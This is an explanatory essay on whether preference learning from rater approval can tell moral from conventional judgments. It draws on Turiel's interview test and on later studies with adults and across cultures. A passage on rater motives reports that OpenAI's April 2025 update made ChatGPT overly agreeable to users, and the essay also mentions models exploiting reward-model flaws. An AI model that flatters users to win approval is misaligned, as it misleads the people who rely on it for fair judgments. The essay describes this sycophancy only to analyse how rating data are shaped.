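# Whether preference learning from rater approval can distinguish moral from conventional judgments

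## What approval ratings record and what would count as a moral judgment

Preference learning trains an AI model on people's choices between answers, so that the model learns to produce the kind of answer people choose. Developers of language models use it to make answers more helpful and less harmful. The people who choose, called raters or annotators, do not normally give their reasons. This is a difficulty for teaching a model morality this way, because people disapprove of bad manners as well as cruelty.

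Suppose a rater scores acts from 1 (unacceptable) to 5 (fine), and gives a 1 to a child who hits a classmate and a 2 to a child who comes to school in pyjamas. The two examples come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*, and most adults would mark both children down. The scores rank the acts by badness but don't record that they seem bad in different ways. If a headteacher announced a pyjama day, nothing would be wrong with the pyjamas, but no announcement would make it all right to hit the classmate. Elliot Turiel, a developmental psychologist, built an interview for children around this contrast in the 1970s. The size of the score doesn't reveal the difference either. Leaving a child out of a game on purpose is a small cruelty and might also get a 2, while giving a lecture in one's underwear breaks a custom and hurts nobody much, but might well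 get a 1.

A moral judgment is a judgment that an act is right or wrong in the sense that cruelty is wrong, whether or not the judgment is correct. A conventional judgment is a judgment that an act is right or wrong because of a local rule or custom that could have been different. An approval rating is only a person's report that they like, accept or prefer an act or an answer, without the reason why.

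### From a choice to a score

In the best-known form of preference learning, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a language model writes two answers to the same request and a rater picks one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, explain that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one from scratch. Comparison also helps with qualities for which nobody can write down a single correct answer, and the survey's examples are safety, politeness, harmlessness, tone and creativity. The rater therefore has to use a single choice to judge both politeness and harmlessness.

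The developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict the raters' choices. It is usually a copy of a language model with the final layer removed and a new one in its place that outputs a single number, the score of an answer. To get from scores to choices, developers commonly use a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

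P(A preferred to B) is the probability that a rater picks answer A over answer B. r(A) and r(B) are the reward model's scores for the two answers, and exp(x) is e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. If the two answers have the same score, exp(0) is 1 and the probability is 1/(1 + 1), or one half. If A scores 2 and B scores 0, exp(−2) is about 0.135 and the probability is 1/(1 + 0.135), or about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

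A father asks what his son should do about a classmate who keeps taking his pencils. Answer A suggests telling the teacher, and answer B suggests hitting the classmate. A mother asks what her daughter should wear on her first day at a new school. Answer A suggests the uniform, and answer B suggests pyjamas. If 88 raters in 100 choose A in each case, a reward model that fits those choices gives A a lead of about 2 points over B in both. The lead measures how reliably raters favour A, and it would be the same even if their reasons in the two cases were entirely different.

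In the last stage, the developers train the original language model further. It writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more probable. A penalty limits how far the model moves from its starting point, partly to prevent it from exploiting flaws in the reward model. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the raters' choices, but the data are still pairs of answers with the preferred one marked.

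When several raters judge the same pair, someone also has to combine their choices, for example by majority vote. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the pooled result as a single score whose meaning depends on which comparisons the developers sampled, how they modelled the labels and what loss they minimised in training. It rejects the view that pooling removes each rater's peculiarities and leaves "what people prefer". Pooling can reduce careless mistakes, but it cannot add a reason that no rater gave.

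A reward model could still treat hitting and wearing pyjamas differently, even though the rater's mark does not separate the two kinds of wrong. The model takes the full text of the answers as input, and it usually begins as a language model trained on an enormous amount of writing about both. If the trained model separates them, the difference has to come from something other than the mark. What the model can recover from raters' choices is a further question, complicated because the choices determine only differences between scores.

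### Three things "genuinely moral" can mean

People who ask whether a model has learned "genuinely moral" judgments may be asking what kind of judgments they are, whether they are correct, or what reasons lie behind them. In *Ethics* (1973), the American philosopher William Frankena separated the first two questions by distinguishing two senses of "moral". The word can mean the opposite of "immoral", which makes it praise, or the opposite of "nonmoral", as in "moral problem" or "moral argument", where it only identifies the kind of thing under discussion. "Parents ought to beat disobedient children" is a moral judgment in the second sense, though most readers will think it a terrible one. "You ought to buy a new suit", one of Frankena's own examples, is a nonmoral judgment, even if it is good advice.

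The two senses are easy to confuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some psychologists offer evidence that a judgment is moral rather than conventional, then write as though they had shown it to be true. People who study AI models can make the same mistake. A model that treats a rule against blasphemy as binding everywhere, whatever the local authorities permit, may be making a moral judgment, but a test that separates moral from conventional judgments can't determine whether blasphemy is wrong.

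Philosophers debated what makes a judgment moral for decades in the second half of the twentieth century. Some held that moral rules must apply to everyone in similar circumstances, some that they must override all other considerations, and some that breaking them must bring social sanctions or guilt. No proposal has come close to general agreement. Defining a moral judgment by its likeness to the judgment that cruelty is wrong therefore relies on an example instead of a theory. The example is good enough to distinguish a moral rule against hitting from a conventional rule about pyjamas. It is less useful for pushing into a queue, which breaks a custom that could have been different but is also unfair to the people waiting.

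Frankena thought that convention differs from morality in dealing with less important matters and resting largely on appearance, taste and convenience. But he thought their sanctions were alike, since neither relies on physical force and both work through praise, blame and similar "signs of favor and disfavor", most of them verbal. An approval rating is one of these signs, so if he is right, ratings record something that morality and convention have in common. Asking raters for a verdict in words might not help much either, because he also observed that people use "right" and "should" in both.

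The remaining meaning concerns reasons. Joshua May, a philosopher at the University of Alabama at Birmingham who had worked with Google DeepMind researchers on how to test models' ethical reasoning, explained it to the university's news service, the UAB Reporter (2026). He distinguishes moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. "You can perform well but not understand," he said. For example, lying to one's spouse is usually wrong, but usually not when the lie protects a surprise party. A competent judge would change the verdict because of the party, but not because the lie was told on a Monday rather than a Tuesday.

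Other work makes a similar distinction. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, describe competence as the capacity to identify, understand and respond to moral reasons, and to act within the limits those reasons set. They break moral reasoning into finding the relevant facts, turning those facts into considerations, weighing the considerations, and recommending an action that fits the weighing. A verdict alone shows only the last step. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, accordingly criticize earlier evaluations for focusing on whether a model predicts the right verdict and neglecting how it reasons. A rater's choice between two answers is also a verdict, so the criticism applies to training data too, at least where the rater has seen no reasoning to judge.

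A training method could succeed in one of these respects and fail in another:

- Raters who all believed in beating disobedient children could train a model to produce judgments of the moral kind that are badly wrong.
- A model might condemn hitting, correctly, only because condemnations of hitting scored well in training. It might then also condemn someone who knocked a child out of the path of a car.
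- A model might sort rules perfectly into moral and conventional, and still give poor advice when two moral rules conflict.

For preference learning, distinguishing moral from conventional judgments mainly requires identifying which kind each judgment is. Whether the judgments are correct is a separate question, since raters could label the kind of every judgment and still give incorrect ratings. The reasons behind a judgment are harder to set aside. The hitting case differs from the pyjama case because pain matters in one and a dress code in the other, and a model that is insensitive to these considerations will probably fail to make the distinction in unfamiliar cases.

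### Where a rater's approval comes from

Even a theory that bases morality entirely on approval has to distinguish moral approval from other kinds. David Hume came close to saying that approval is all there is to morality. In *A Treatise of Human Nature*, he argued that to call a character virtuous is to feel a certain pleasure in contemplating it. But he added that not every pleasure counts. Good music and good wine both please us, yet nobody concludes that the wine is harmonious or that the music has a good flavour. Moral approval is the particular kind of pleasure that arises when a person considers a character in general, setting aside their own interest. A thumbs-up does not record whether the rater felt this kind of pleasure or another.

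In the simplest case, a rater's approval expresses her own moral view. She reads an answer that recommends hitting the classmate, thinks this would be wrong, and picks the other answer. Developers who hope to teach a model ethics through ratings presumably have this case in mind.

The rater may instead be reporting what she thinks other people accept. Bicchieri and Sontuoso's *Game theoretic accounts of norms* sets out Cristina Bicchieri's view that people's preference for following a social norm depends on believing that others will follow it and that others think it ought to be followed. A rater with both beliefs about school clothes can mark down wearing pyjamas to school without caring about it herself. Other people's expectations are a good basis for judging a convention, since they are most of what makes the pyjamas wrong there, but they are weaker evidence for judging cruelty. A rater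 who privately thinks smacking children is wrong, but lives where most parents do it, may approve an answer that recommends it because she thinks the average user would not object.

Rating instructions often don't specify which of these reports the developers want. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) cites the instructions for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, which told raters to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". A rater could reasonably take that as a request to apply company policy, her own sense of those words, or her community's standards. Coyne suspects that such confusion partly explains why raters disagree so often. More specific questions, such as "Which best fits company policy?" or "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?", make it clearer which standard to use. But the second question still doesn't distinguish offence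 at cruelty from offence at bad taste.

Approval ratings also reflect how much people like being agreed with. This matters most when the rater also asked the question, as with the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in a chatbot. If a man describes a quarrel with his sister and the chatbot tells him that she behaved badly, he may press thumbs-up in the sincere belief that he is approving of a fair judgment. *Expanding on sycophancy*, OpenAI's account of an April 2025 update that made ChatGPT too agreeable, reports that the update added a reward signal based on these ratings. OpenAI concluded that such feedback can favour more agreeable answers and had probably amplified the problem. The company still regards the signal as often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something has gone wrong, but the rating alone does not show what went wrong.

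Hume recognized this last source. He wrote that people usually think their enemies are vicious and find it hard to admit that an enemy's voice is musical. He believed that a person of "temper and judgment" could keep the feelings apart. Perhaps some raters can, but the rating looks the same whether or not they did.

A single choice can also have several sources. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and that the resulting preference does not preserve the content of those reasons and values. They also argue that applied training methods confuse judgments about a specific norm with preferences all things considered. A rater might find answer A slightly unkind, but pick it because it is also better mannered, closer to what her neighbours would say and more flattering to herself.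 Her moral judgment that A was unkind was part of her decision, but the data contain only her vote for A.

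## Turiel's test: which rules children think could be changed

Turiel had much the same problem with children that developers have with raters, because a four-year-old will call both hitting and wearing pyjamas to school wrong. When he began his work, an influential theory of moral development held that children of that age see no difference between the two.

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget and the American psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg, who had taught Turiel, both thought that moral understanding develops in stages, and that in the first stage morality is a set of rules that other people impose and enforce. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kohlberg held that children between about two and a half and six judge an act wrong because they know it is likely to be punished, and that they understand little more than that by "wrong". In his view, they come to see some rules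 as moral and others as custom only as they grow up.

If that were true of everybody, and not just of small children, disapproval would vary only in strength, and an approval rating would leave out very little. Turiel suspected that children have two kinds of disapproval from an early age. He agreed with his teacher that children work out morality by reasoning about their own experience, but in 1977 he argued that morality and convention are "distinct domains" and do not develop from a single early idea of wrongness. To show this, he needed a way to tell which kind of judgment a child was making without relying on her to know the words "moral" and "conventional".

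### Four questions about a swing

The interview begins with a short story about something familiar. In one, a child who wants a swing pushes another child off it. In another, a child calls the teacher by her first name. The interviewer then asks four questions, adapting the wording to the age and culture of the person answering.

The interviewer first asks whether the child in the story did something wrong. Most children say yes to both stories, so the interviewer learns only that there is a judgment to investigate.

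Next the interviewer asks whether it would still be wrong to push people off swings if the teacher allowed it or the school had no rule against it. Someone who says yes is treating the wrongness as independent of authority. Turiel drew here on the philosopher Alan Gewirth, who held that neither people's own wishes nor an institution's practices can release them from a moral obligation. If a headteacher drops the rule about first names, using them becomes fine, but dropping the rule about swings should not make it fine to push people off them.

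The third question tests generalizability by moving the act to another school, country or time. It comes from the philosopher R. M. Hare's claim that moral rules are "universalizable". Hare meant this as a point about language, namely that a moral rule may not contain names or phrases that single out a particular individual. Turiel turned it into a prediction about what people will say. A girl who thinks pushing is morally wrong at her own school should also think it wrong for a child in a town she has never visited.

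Finally, the interviewer asks why the act is wrong. Turiel expected people to explain moral wrongs by citing harm, injustice or someone's rights, and conventional wrongs by citing custom, the teacher's orders, the likelihood of punishment or the need to keep a group running smoothly.

Researchers classify a child's judgment by her answers about wrongness, authority and generalizability, which are called criterion judgments. If she says an act is wrong, would still be wrong with permission and is wrong elsewhere too, they count her judgment as moral. If she says it is wrong here but would be all right with permission or at a different school, they count it as conventional. They use her reasons as a separate check. A person who gives one moral and one conventional answer fits neither category, which became a problem when researchers tested adults and people in other cultures.

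*Social Domain Theory*, an introduction to the research that grew out of Turiel's work, reproduces an interview with a four-year-old girl who had seen a boy hit another child too hard at her preschool. She knew there was a rule against hitting hard. When the interviewer asked whether hitting hard would be all right if there were no rule, she said no, "Because he could get hurt and start to cry," and didn't mention punishment. On Kohlberg's account, a child her age should have had little to say once the rule was gone.

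The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Turiel adopted some of philosophers' disputed proposals about what makes a judgment moral, without trying to settle the dispute. So he did not prove that these questions pick out moral judgments. The case for the test is empirical. If acts that nearly everyone would call moral wrongs reliably get one pattern of answers, and acts that nearly everyone would call breaches of convention get the other, the questions are probably picking up a real difference.

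### What the children answered

The early studies include Turiel and Larry Nucci's 1978 study of preschool children, one by Judith Smetana in 1981, and one by Nucci and Nucci in 1982. Together they cover ages from toddlers to adults. The moral stories in studies from this period typically involved unprovoked hitting, stealing, or destroying someone's property, while the conventional ones involved chewing gum in class, talking without raising one's hand, or calling the teacher by her first name.

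The participants usually called all of these wrong. They said that hitting and stealing would still be wrong with permission and in other places, mostly because of the harm. They said chewing gum was wrong only while those in charge forbade it, and their reasons were about rules, expectations and getting into trouble. Most children distinguished the two kinds of act by their fourth birthday, and many did so earlier. Other researchers found the same pattern in children with various developmental disorders, including autism. *How Do Children Socially Learn from Narrative Fiction*, a review, counts more than 100 studies in this tradition. It describes three-year-olds who consider hitting wrong even where teachers and parents allow it, but who accept that schools may differ over what to call the teacher.

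Interviews with three-year-olds are limited because they ask very young children hypothetical questions. In experiments without such questions, young children also behave as though they see a difference between moral and conventional rules. *Young Children and Adults Show Differential Arousal to Moral and Conventional Transgressions* (Yucel, Hepach and Vaish, 2020) describes earlier experiments in which three-year-olds protested when a puppet tried to opt out of a moral rule, but let it opt out of a conventional one. Children of the same age enforced moral rules on both members of their own group and outsiders, but enforced conventional rules only on their own group.

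A recent experiment complicates the claim about the fourth birthday. In *No Fair!*, Yucel, Brence and Vaish (2026) showed American four-year-olds short videos in which a child did something harmful, such as hitting or tearing up a picture, or broke a classroom convention, such as by wearing pyjamas or walking away during story time. When a child in one group of 30 rated an act as bad, a recorded voice asked whether it would be okay if the teacher said so. The answer was "not okay" 70% of the time for harmful acts and 64% of the time for breaches of convention, a difference well within what chance would produce. An earlier study with four-year-olds had found a similar result.

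A researcher who relied on this question alone would have classified most of the children's judgments about pyjamas and story time as moral. Thirty children are too few to overturn decades of interviews, and a child who has just called pyjamas bad may be sticking to her answer. Kohlberg and Piaget were still wrong to think that young children have only one idea of a rule. But the distinction between moral and conventional rules becomes clearer as children get older, and a single yes-or-no question is a rough way to detect it in four-year-olds.

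### Whether feeling or harm explains the answers

Turiel thought children reach the moral pattern by reasoning. A child sees someone get pushed off a swing and cry, and connects this with pain she has felt herself. She compares what happened with what would have happened without the push, judges that no push would have been better, and concludes, without an adult having to tell her, that people ought not to push. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reasonably finds gaps in this account. "It would be better if she weren't hurt" does not logically imply "people ought not to hurt her", and it is unclear how the child gets from there to the view that a teacher's permission is irrelevant.

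The philosopher Shaun Nichols offered a different explanation in *Norms with feeling* (2002). He proposed that children learn both kinds of rule mainly from parents and others around them. Some of the forbidden acts would upset us even without a rule, because we respond to a victim's suffering. Nichols thought this emotional response makes people treat a rule as more than a convention. If so, harm should not be essential, and people should give similar answers about a rule against something harmless but revolting.

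Nichols tested this with table manners. Participants read stories about a child hitting another child, a child wearing pyjamas to school, and disgusting behaviour. In one of the disgusting stories, a man called Bill spits into his glass of water at a dinner party before drinking it. To test authority independence, Nichols asked whether this would be OK if the hosts had said beforehand that anyone could spit in their food or drink. The answers about disgusting behaviour resembled those about hitting more than those about pyjamas, although participants explained them by disgust rather than harm. The resemblance was limited, because American college students thought Bill's behaviour was wrong whatever the hosts said but did not extend that judgment to other places.

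In a second experiment, participants judged the stories and then filled in a questionnaire about how easily they felt disgust. High scorers rated the disgusting acts as more serious than low scorers did, and low scorers were more likely to say the acts were fine if the hosts allowed them. This looks like good evidence for Nichols, since everyone judged the same acts and only the strength of the feeling differed. If he is right, Turiel's questions identify rules backed by strong feelings, a much more mixed group than rules about harm, justice and rights.

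Nichols had assumed that Bill's spitting affected nobody else. In a 2009 study, Edward Royzman, Robert Leeman and Jonathan Baron repeated the experiment and asked participants whether the spitting had affected anyone negatively. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 71% judged that it had affected the other guests, and those who saw harm were more likely to say that Bill's behaviour was wrong even with the hosts' permission.

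People who have just condemned a man for spitting in his glass may describe themselves as easily disgusted as a result. In their second experiment, Royzman, Leeman and Baron therefore gave the disgust questionnaire two weeks before the stories. They then asked whether the act would still be wrong if there were no social norm against it, or in a country where people thought it was fine. The answers were no longer detectably related to disgust scores, but they were related to ratings of harm.

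These results favour harm over disgust, but they are correlations, so some participants may have decided that spitting was wrong and then looked for a victim to justify it. Another problem is that the guests at Bill's table are upset partly because their culture has taught them what to expect at dinner. In a later paper, Royzman and two other colleagues distinguished such harm, which depends on existing norms, from the harm of an act like hitting, which does not. If everyone at the party really were happy with the hosts' announcement, much of the harm would disappear, so a participant who still condemns Bill is either imagining guests who mind anyway or responding to something else.

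Other evidence also makes disgust look less important. Landy and Piazza accept that people prone to disgust condemn moral wrongs more severely, but argue that this is part of a general tendency for people who experience strong feelings of many kinds to make more extreme judgments about many things. That would explain Nichols's finding on seriousness without a special link between disgust and morality. Experimenters have also tried to make people feel disgusted and then measured whether they judge more harshly. According to the review *Moral judgment as information processing*, an analysis of more than 50 such studies found a very small average effect, about a tenth of a standard deviation, which disappeared once the analysts corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results.

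Royzman, Goodwin and Leeman (2011) took another approach in *When sentimental rules collide*. They gave participants dilemmas in which somebody could save a twin from paralysis or death only by committing incest. Disgust supports the rule against incest, and sympathy supports the duty to rescue a sibling. If a rule gets its moral weight from the strength of the feeling, easily disgusted people should tend to favour refusing, and very sympathetic people should tend to favour the rescue. Across three studies, participants' emotions predicted their answers poorly, and their view of the relative downsides of each choice predicted them better. This counts against Nichols less directly than the 2009 experiments do, because his theory was about how people classify a rule, not what they do when two rules conflict.

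There is still evidence that feeling is involved. Yucel, Hepach and Vaish measured the pupils of three- and four-year-olds and of adults, and found that both groups showed more arousal at moral transgressions than at conventional ones. But the arousal might be a cause of the judgment or an effect of it, or might come from seeing a person get hurt. Explanations based on harm and on feeling are hard to separate in practice, because pointing out harm usually stirs feeling as well. Yucel and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which children and adults judged an unequal division more severely, and closer to how they judged hitting, when the experimenters drew attention to its harmful consequences. They suggest that this made the harm easier to see, and that the harm's emotional side may have focused people's attention.

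Perceived harm is the better explanation of the answers in Nichols's own test case. How people come to treat harm as special is less settled. Royzman, Leeman and Baron speculated that humans have an evolved prohibition on harming one another, so that learned rules about harm automatically seem independent of authority. Their data are compatible with this but hardly establish it, and they don't rule out that emotion helps children learn which acts hurt. The philosopher Eggers reviewed the wider evidence in *Are emotions necessary and sufficient for moral judgement* (2022) and found no compelling case that emotions are either necessary or sufficient for a moral judgment.

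### Wrong, and how wrong

Researchers in Turiel's tradition don't classify judgments by strength of disapproval. They sometimes ask how much punishment someone deserves, but Smetana, Jambon and Ball wrote in 2018 that the answers are less informative than criterion judgments, because "all rule violations are, by definition ...".

A rating scale might distinguish moral from conventional judgments better than a plain "wrong" does, since people usually think hitting is worse than chewing gum. Kelly, Stich and colleagues (2007), in *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction*, include seriousness in the pattern of answers that earlier studies had associated with moral transgressions. On average, the four-year-olds in Yucel, Brence and Vaish's experiment also rated the harmful acts worse than the conventional ones on a nine-point scale. Their answers about the teacher's permission did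 not separate the two kinds of act, so a follow-up question does not always reveal more than a rating.

But an average over several acts doesn't help much in classifying a single act. The children's ratings of harmful and conventional acts were much closer to each other than to their ratings of harmless play. They also rated taking more chalk than another child about as bad as breaking a classroom convention. Turiel counted justice as a moral matter, but the ratings alone gave no reason to group taking extra chalk with hitting.

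Differences in seriousness may also have exaggerated how clearly children separated moral from conventional rules in the original interviews. Hitting and chewing gum differ in how bad they are as well as in kind. In a 2002 conference paper later cited by the philosopher David Shoemaker, Elizabeth Fitton and Ann Dowker compared moral and conventional transgressions that children considered equally serious. The children failed to distinguish them by whether they depended on a rule, how obligatory they were or the reasons for them, and even tended to regard the conventional behaviour as more obligatory. One conference paper is weak evidence against so many published studies, but matching acts for seriousness is a sensible control, and anyone who uses Turiel's questions to sort ratings should do it first.

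An approval rating answers the first of Turiel's questions, whether an act is wrong, and sometimes indicates how wrong. A rater might give a 2 both to wearing pyjamas to school and to leaving a classmate out of a game. An interviewer could then tell her that the headteacher now allows both and ask her to rate them again. If she raises the score for pyjamas to 5 but keeps the other at 2, her new ratings show a difference that the original ones did not.

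## Adults and other cultures: where the test's answers come apart

Adults disapprove of many acts that rarely come up in a schoolyard, such as flogging, incest and blasphemy, and developers may ask raters anywhere in the world to judge a model's answers about them. Turiel's questions would help sort those ratings if people's judgments of these acts followed the same pattern as children's judgments of hitting and chewing gum. Psychologists, anthropologists and philosophers have argued for about forty years over whether they do.

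### Why the answers have to go together

Because Turiel built his questions on disputed philosophical proposals, his defenders need some other reason to think that the questions identify moral judgments. One suggestion is that moral judgment is a natural kind, like gold. People could point to gold long before they knew what it was. Chemists studied samples that everyone agreed were gold, found that their atoms all had 79 protons, and could then test whether a doubtful lump was gold. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in 1975 that such discoveries can settle what a word like "gold" means.

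The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the natural-kind defence of Turiel's test to a sketch by Kelly and colleagues, which the philosophers Victor Kumar and Stephen Stich later developed. The defence uses judgments about hitting a classmate in the same way as the agreed samples of gold. If authority independence and generalizability reliably occur together in such clear cases, psychologists can use them to classify unclear ones, such as judgments about blasphemy.

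The defence fails if people's judgments often have one feature without the other, or if their judgments about obvious moral wrongs regularly lack them. Kumar allows some exceptions, and some exist. In a 1993 study by Nucci and Turiel, Orthodox Jewish children thought that breaking certain religious rules was wrong even if the authorities permitted it, but did not extend this judgment to everyone else.

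This defence would still hold if people gave both moral answers about an act that harmed nobody, because the features would still occur together. Such a finding would refute Turiel's further claim that moral judgments concern harm, justice and rights. Much of the cross-cultural research is about that claim.

### A widow who eats fish

In *Culture and moral development*, Shweder, Mahapatra and Miller (1987) asked questions like Turiel's in interviews with adults and children from Brahman and "Untouchable" families in Bhubaneswar, a Hindu temple town in eastern India. They compared these families with Christian and Jewish families who lived near the University of Chicago.

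Both groups thought it morally wrong for a man to kick a dog that was sleeping on the road. They disagreed about a widow who eats fish two or three times a week, and about an eldest son who has a haircut and eats chicken the day after his father's death. The Americans saw nothing wrong with either, but the Indians considered both serious wrongs and gave moral answers to the follow-up questions. The Indians treated very few of the practices in the study as conventional, even though the study covered food, dress and how to address people.

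Turiel, Melanie Killen and Charles Helwig replied that the Indian participants believed these acts did harm. In Bhubaneswar, people thought that a son who ate chicken so soon would prevent his father's soul from receiving salvation. They also believed that fish, a "hot" food, would stimulate the widow's sexual appetite, and that she might then have sex, which would offend her husband's spirit and lead to great suffering. On this account, the Indians and the Americans share a principle against harming others but disagree about what happens to the dead.

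The reply is convincing for these two acts, and Shweder himself had earlier recorded the belief about the father's soul. But it relies on beliefs common in the town rather than on each participant's answer to a question about harm. Without such answers, a defender of Turiel could explain almost any moral judgment by finding a belief in some invisible injury.

### Harmless offences in Philadelphia and Brazil

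Haidt, Koller and Dias (1993), in *Affect, Culture, and Morality, or Is It Wrong to Eat Your Dog?*, did ask about harm. They interviewed 360 people in Philadelphia and two Brazilian cities, Porto Alegre in the wealthy south and Recife in the poorer north-east. In each city they interviewed 30 adults and 30 children from each of two social classes, higher and lower. The higher-class adults were university students. The lower-class adults included people approached outside a McDonald's in Philadelphia, maids and gardeners in Porto Alegre, and night-school pupils in Recife.

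The researchers wrote stories about acts that would offend people but hurt nobody. In one, a woman cuts up her national flag and cleans her bathroom with the pieces. In another, a family eats its dog after a car has killed it. A brother and sister kiss passionately in secret. A son breaks a promise to his dying mother to visit her grave every week. A man has sex with a dead chicken, then cooks and eats it, a story the researchers didn't give to the children. For comparison, they added stories about a girl who pushes a boy off a swing, a boy who doesn't wear his school uniform and a man who eats with his hands.

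After each story, the interviewer asked whether the act was wrong, whether it hurt anyone, whether seeing it would bother the participant, and whether someone should stop or punish the person. To test generalizability, the interviewer described one country where people often did the same thing and another where they never did, then asked whether both customs were OK or one of them was bad. The table gives the percentage of adults who said one custom was bad, and so treated the act as wrong everywhere.

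| Adults | Pushing a boy off a swing | Not wearing school uniform | Average for the five offensive acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia, students | 67% | 7% | 14% |
| Philadelphia, lower class | 87% | 10% | 63% |
| Porto Alegre, students | 60% | 13% | 29% |
| Porto Alegre, lower class | 87% | 20% | 64% |
| Recife, students | 50% | 14% | 26% |
| Recife, lower class | 83% | 40% | 70% |

Among adults, class mattered much more than city, although Shweder had expected a difference between countries. The students in Recife answered more like the students in Philadelphia than like their poorer neighbours. Among children, city also mattered a great deal. Lower-class children in Recife treated 93% of the offensive acts as wrong everywhere, compared with only 25% for higher-class children in Philadelphia.

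Beliefs about hidden harm don't explain the gap between classes. The six adult groups saw harm about equally often, usually to the person who did the act. The gap remained when Haidt and colleagues counted only answers from people who said an act hurt nobody but would bother them. Race doesn't explain it either, at least not everywhere. In Philadelphia, all the students were white and all the lower-class participants were black, but in Porto Alegre all the participants were white and the gap was still large.

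A stronger objection is that Haidt and colleagues used the question about punishment as one of their two signs of a moral judgment. Turiel's colleagues don't use it to classify judgments, and Haidt's own results support them. Of all the adults, 60% would have stopped or punished the boy without a uniform, but only 17% thought his behaviour wrong everywhere. The results in the table don't depend on this question, so the objection doesn't affect the difference between classes. But the interviewers never asked whether an authority could make the acts acceptable, so the study tested only half of Turiel's pattern.

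Renatas Berniūnas and colleagues filled this gap in two studies, one in Mongolia (2016) and one with Chinese participants (2020). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, their stories included eating a pet dog that had been run over, cleaning a toilet with the national flag and defecating in a Buddhist temple. The researchers asked whether anyone was harmed, then asked questions similar to Turiel's about authority and other places. Participants gave moral answers about many acts they had called harmless.

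Turiel had found something similar in the United States. In 1991 he, Carolyn Hildebrandt and Cecilia Wainryb reported that many students thought incest was wrong in every country, regardless of the law. These students typically justified their view by custom, religion, or what is biologically or psychologically normal, rather than by harm. Turiel and his co-authors recognized that the answers fit the moral pattern but reserved the word "moral" for more typical cases. They could define the word that way, but a researcher who wants to discover what moral judgments are about can't exclude the atypical ones by definition.

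The evidence therefore counts against the claim that Turiel's questions pick out only judgments about harm, justice and rights, though it comes from only two studies by one group. The natural-kind defence is still tenable, since the Mongolian and Chinese participants often gave both moral answers together.

### Imagining that the rule is gone

Some people who say an act would be wrong everywhere may have misjudged the question. To answer it, they have to set aside the rules they live by, imagine a place with different ones, and ask whether the act would still cause harm there. Edward Royzman, Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin suggested in 2014 that people differ in how readily they do this.

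In one study, American adults took the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In the best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants with lower scores were more likely to say that wearing pyjamas to work would not be OK even in a culture where everyone had agreed to allow it. If these participants had failed to imagine the agreement properly, their answers would look like moral judgments even though they were objecting to a breach of local custom.

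Royzman, Landy and Goodwin speculated that this explains Haidt's class differences. Other research has linked poverty to poorer performance on cognitive tests, and they suggested that the lower-class participants gave the moral answers because of "cognitive limitations". They did not test this by comparing richer and poorer participants, and the Encyclopedia rightly urges scepticism.

Haidt's figures give a further reason to doubt it. Lower-class adults in Philadelphia could imagine a country without school uniforms. Only 10% of them thought the boy's clothes were wrong everywhere, while 87% thought this of the push off the swing, and they separated the two kinds of act at least as sharply as the students did. They gave moral answers about the dog and the flag but not about the uniform, which suggests that they viewed dogs and flags differently from the students. The speculation might fit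 the lower-class children in Recife better, since 87% of them said that not wearing a uniform was wrong everywhere. But Haidt and colleagues had noticed in pilot interviews that many children condemned every breach of custom in the strongest terms, and feared that the children were trying to show how good they were.

### Whipping, spanking and slavery

The natural-kind defence is in doubt if people often think that plainly harmful acts become acceptable with permission or in another century. Kelly and colleagues noticed that earlier studies were unlikely to reveal such judgments, because nearly all the harmful acts in those studies were things a child might do at school. They asked 1,635 people about harmful acts from adult life in an online survey. Each participant judged two versions of one act.

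In one pair of stories, a ship's officer gives a drunken sailor five lashes. About 90% of participants said this was not OK on an American cargo ship in 2004. About half said it was OK three hundred years ago, when it was common and legal. Permission made a large difference too. 5% accepted a teacher spanking a disruptive pupil against the law and her principal's orders, but 44% accepted it when both allowed it. When a sergeant physically abused elite soldiers in a simulated interrogation, 9% accepted it if it was forbidden and 58% if it was allowed.

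The slavery result is weaker. Participants were slightly more accepting of slavery in ancient Greece and Rome (11%) than in the American South (7%). Kelly and colleagues call this difference dramatic as well, which seems too strong because about nine in ten participants condemned both. The order of the two versions also affected answers in most scenarios, and the researchers were unsure how to interpret this.

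Sousa, Holbrook and Piazza (2009) objected that many participants would have thought some of these harms were justified. Soldiers may need rough training, and some people believe that spanking is good for a child. If the Pentagon approves the training, a participant may take this as a sign that it works. She would then change her verdict because she thinks the facts are different, not because she regards the ban on abusing people as a convention. Sousa and his co-authors repeated part of the survey and asked people to explain their answers. They concluded that when people think a harmful act is unjust or violates someone's rights, they do judge it wrong everywhere, whatever the authorities permit.

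Other experiments support this explanation. Piazza, Sousa and Holbrook (2013), in *Authority dependence and judgments of utilitarian harm*, asked people about physically abusing a prisoner to get information that might prevent terrorist attacks. Participants' judgments depended partly on whether the military authority had prohibited or prescribed the abuse, but the ruling had no influence when the abuse definitely produced the benefit. We would expect this if people use a ruling as evidence about whether the harm is worthwhile. In experiments reported in *Folk Moral Objectivism* (2021), participants were much more likely to regard harmful acts as objectively wrong, and wrong everywhere, when the acts were unjust.

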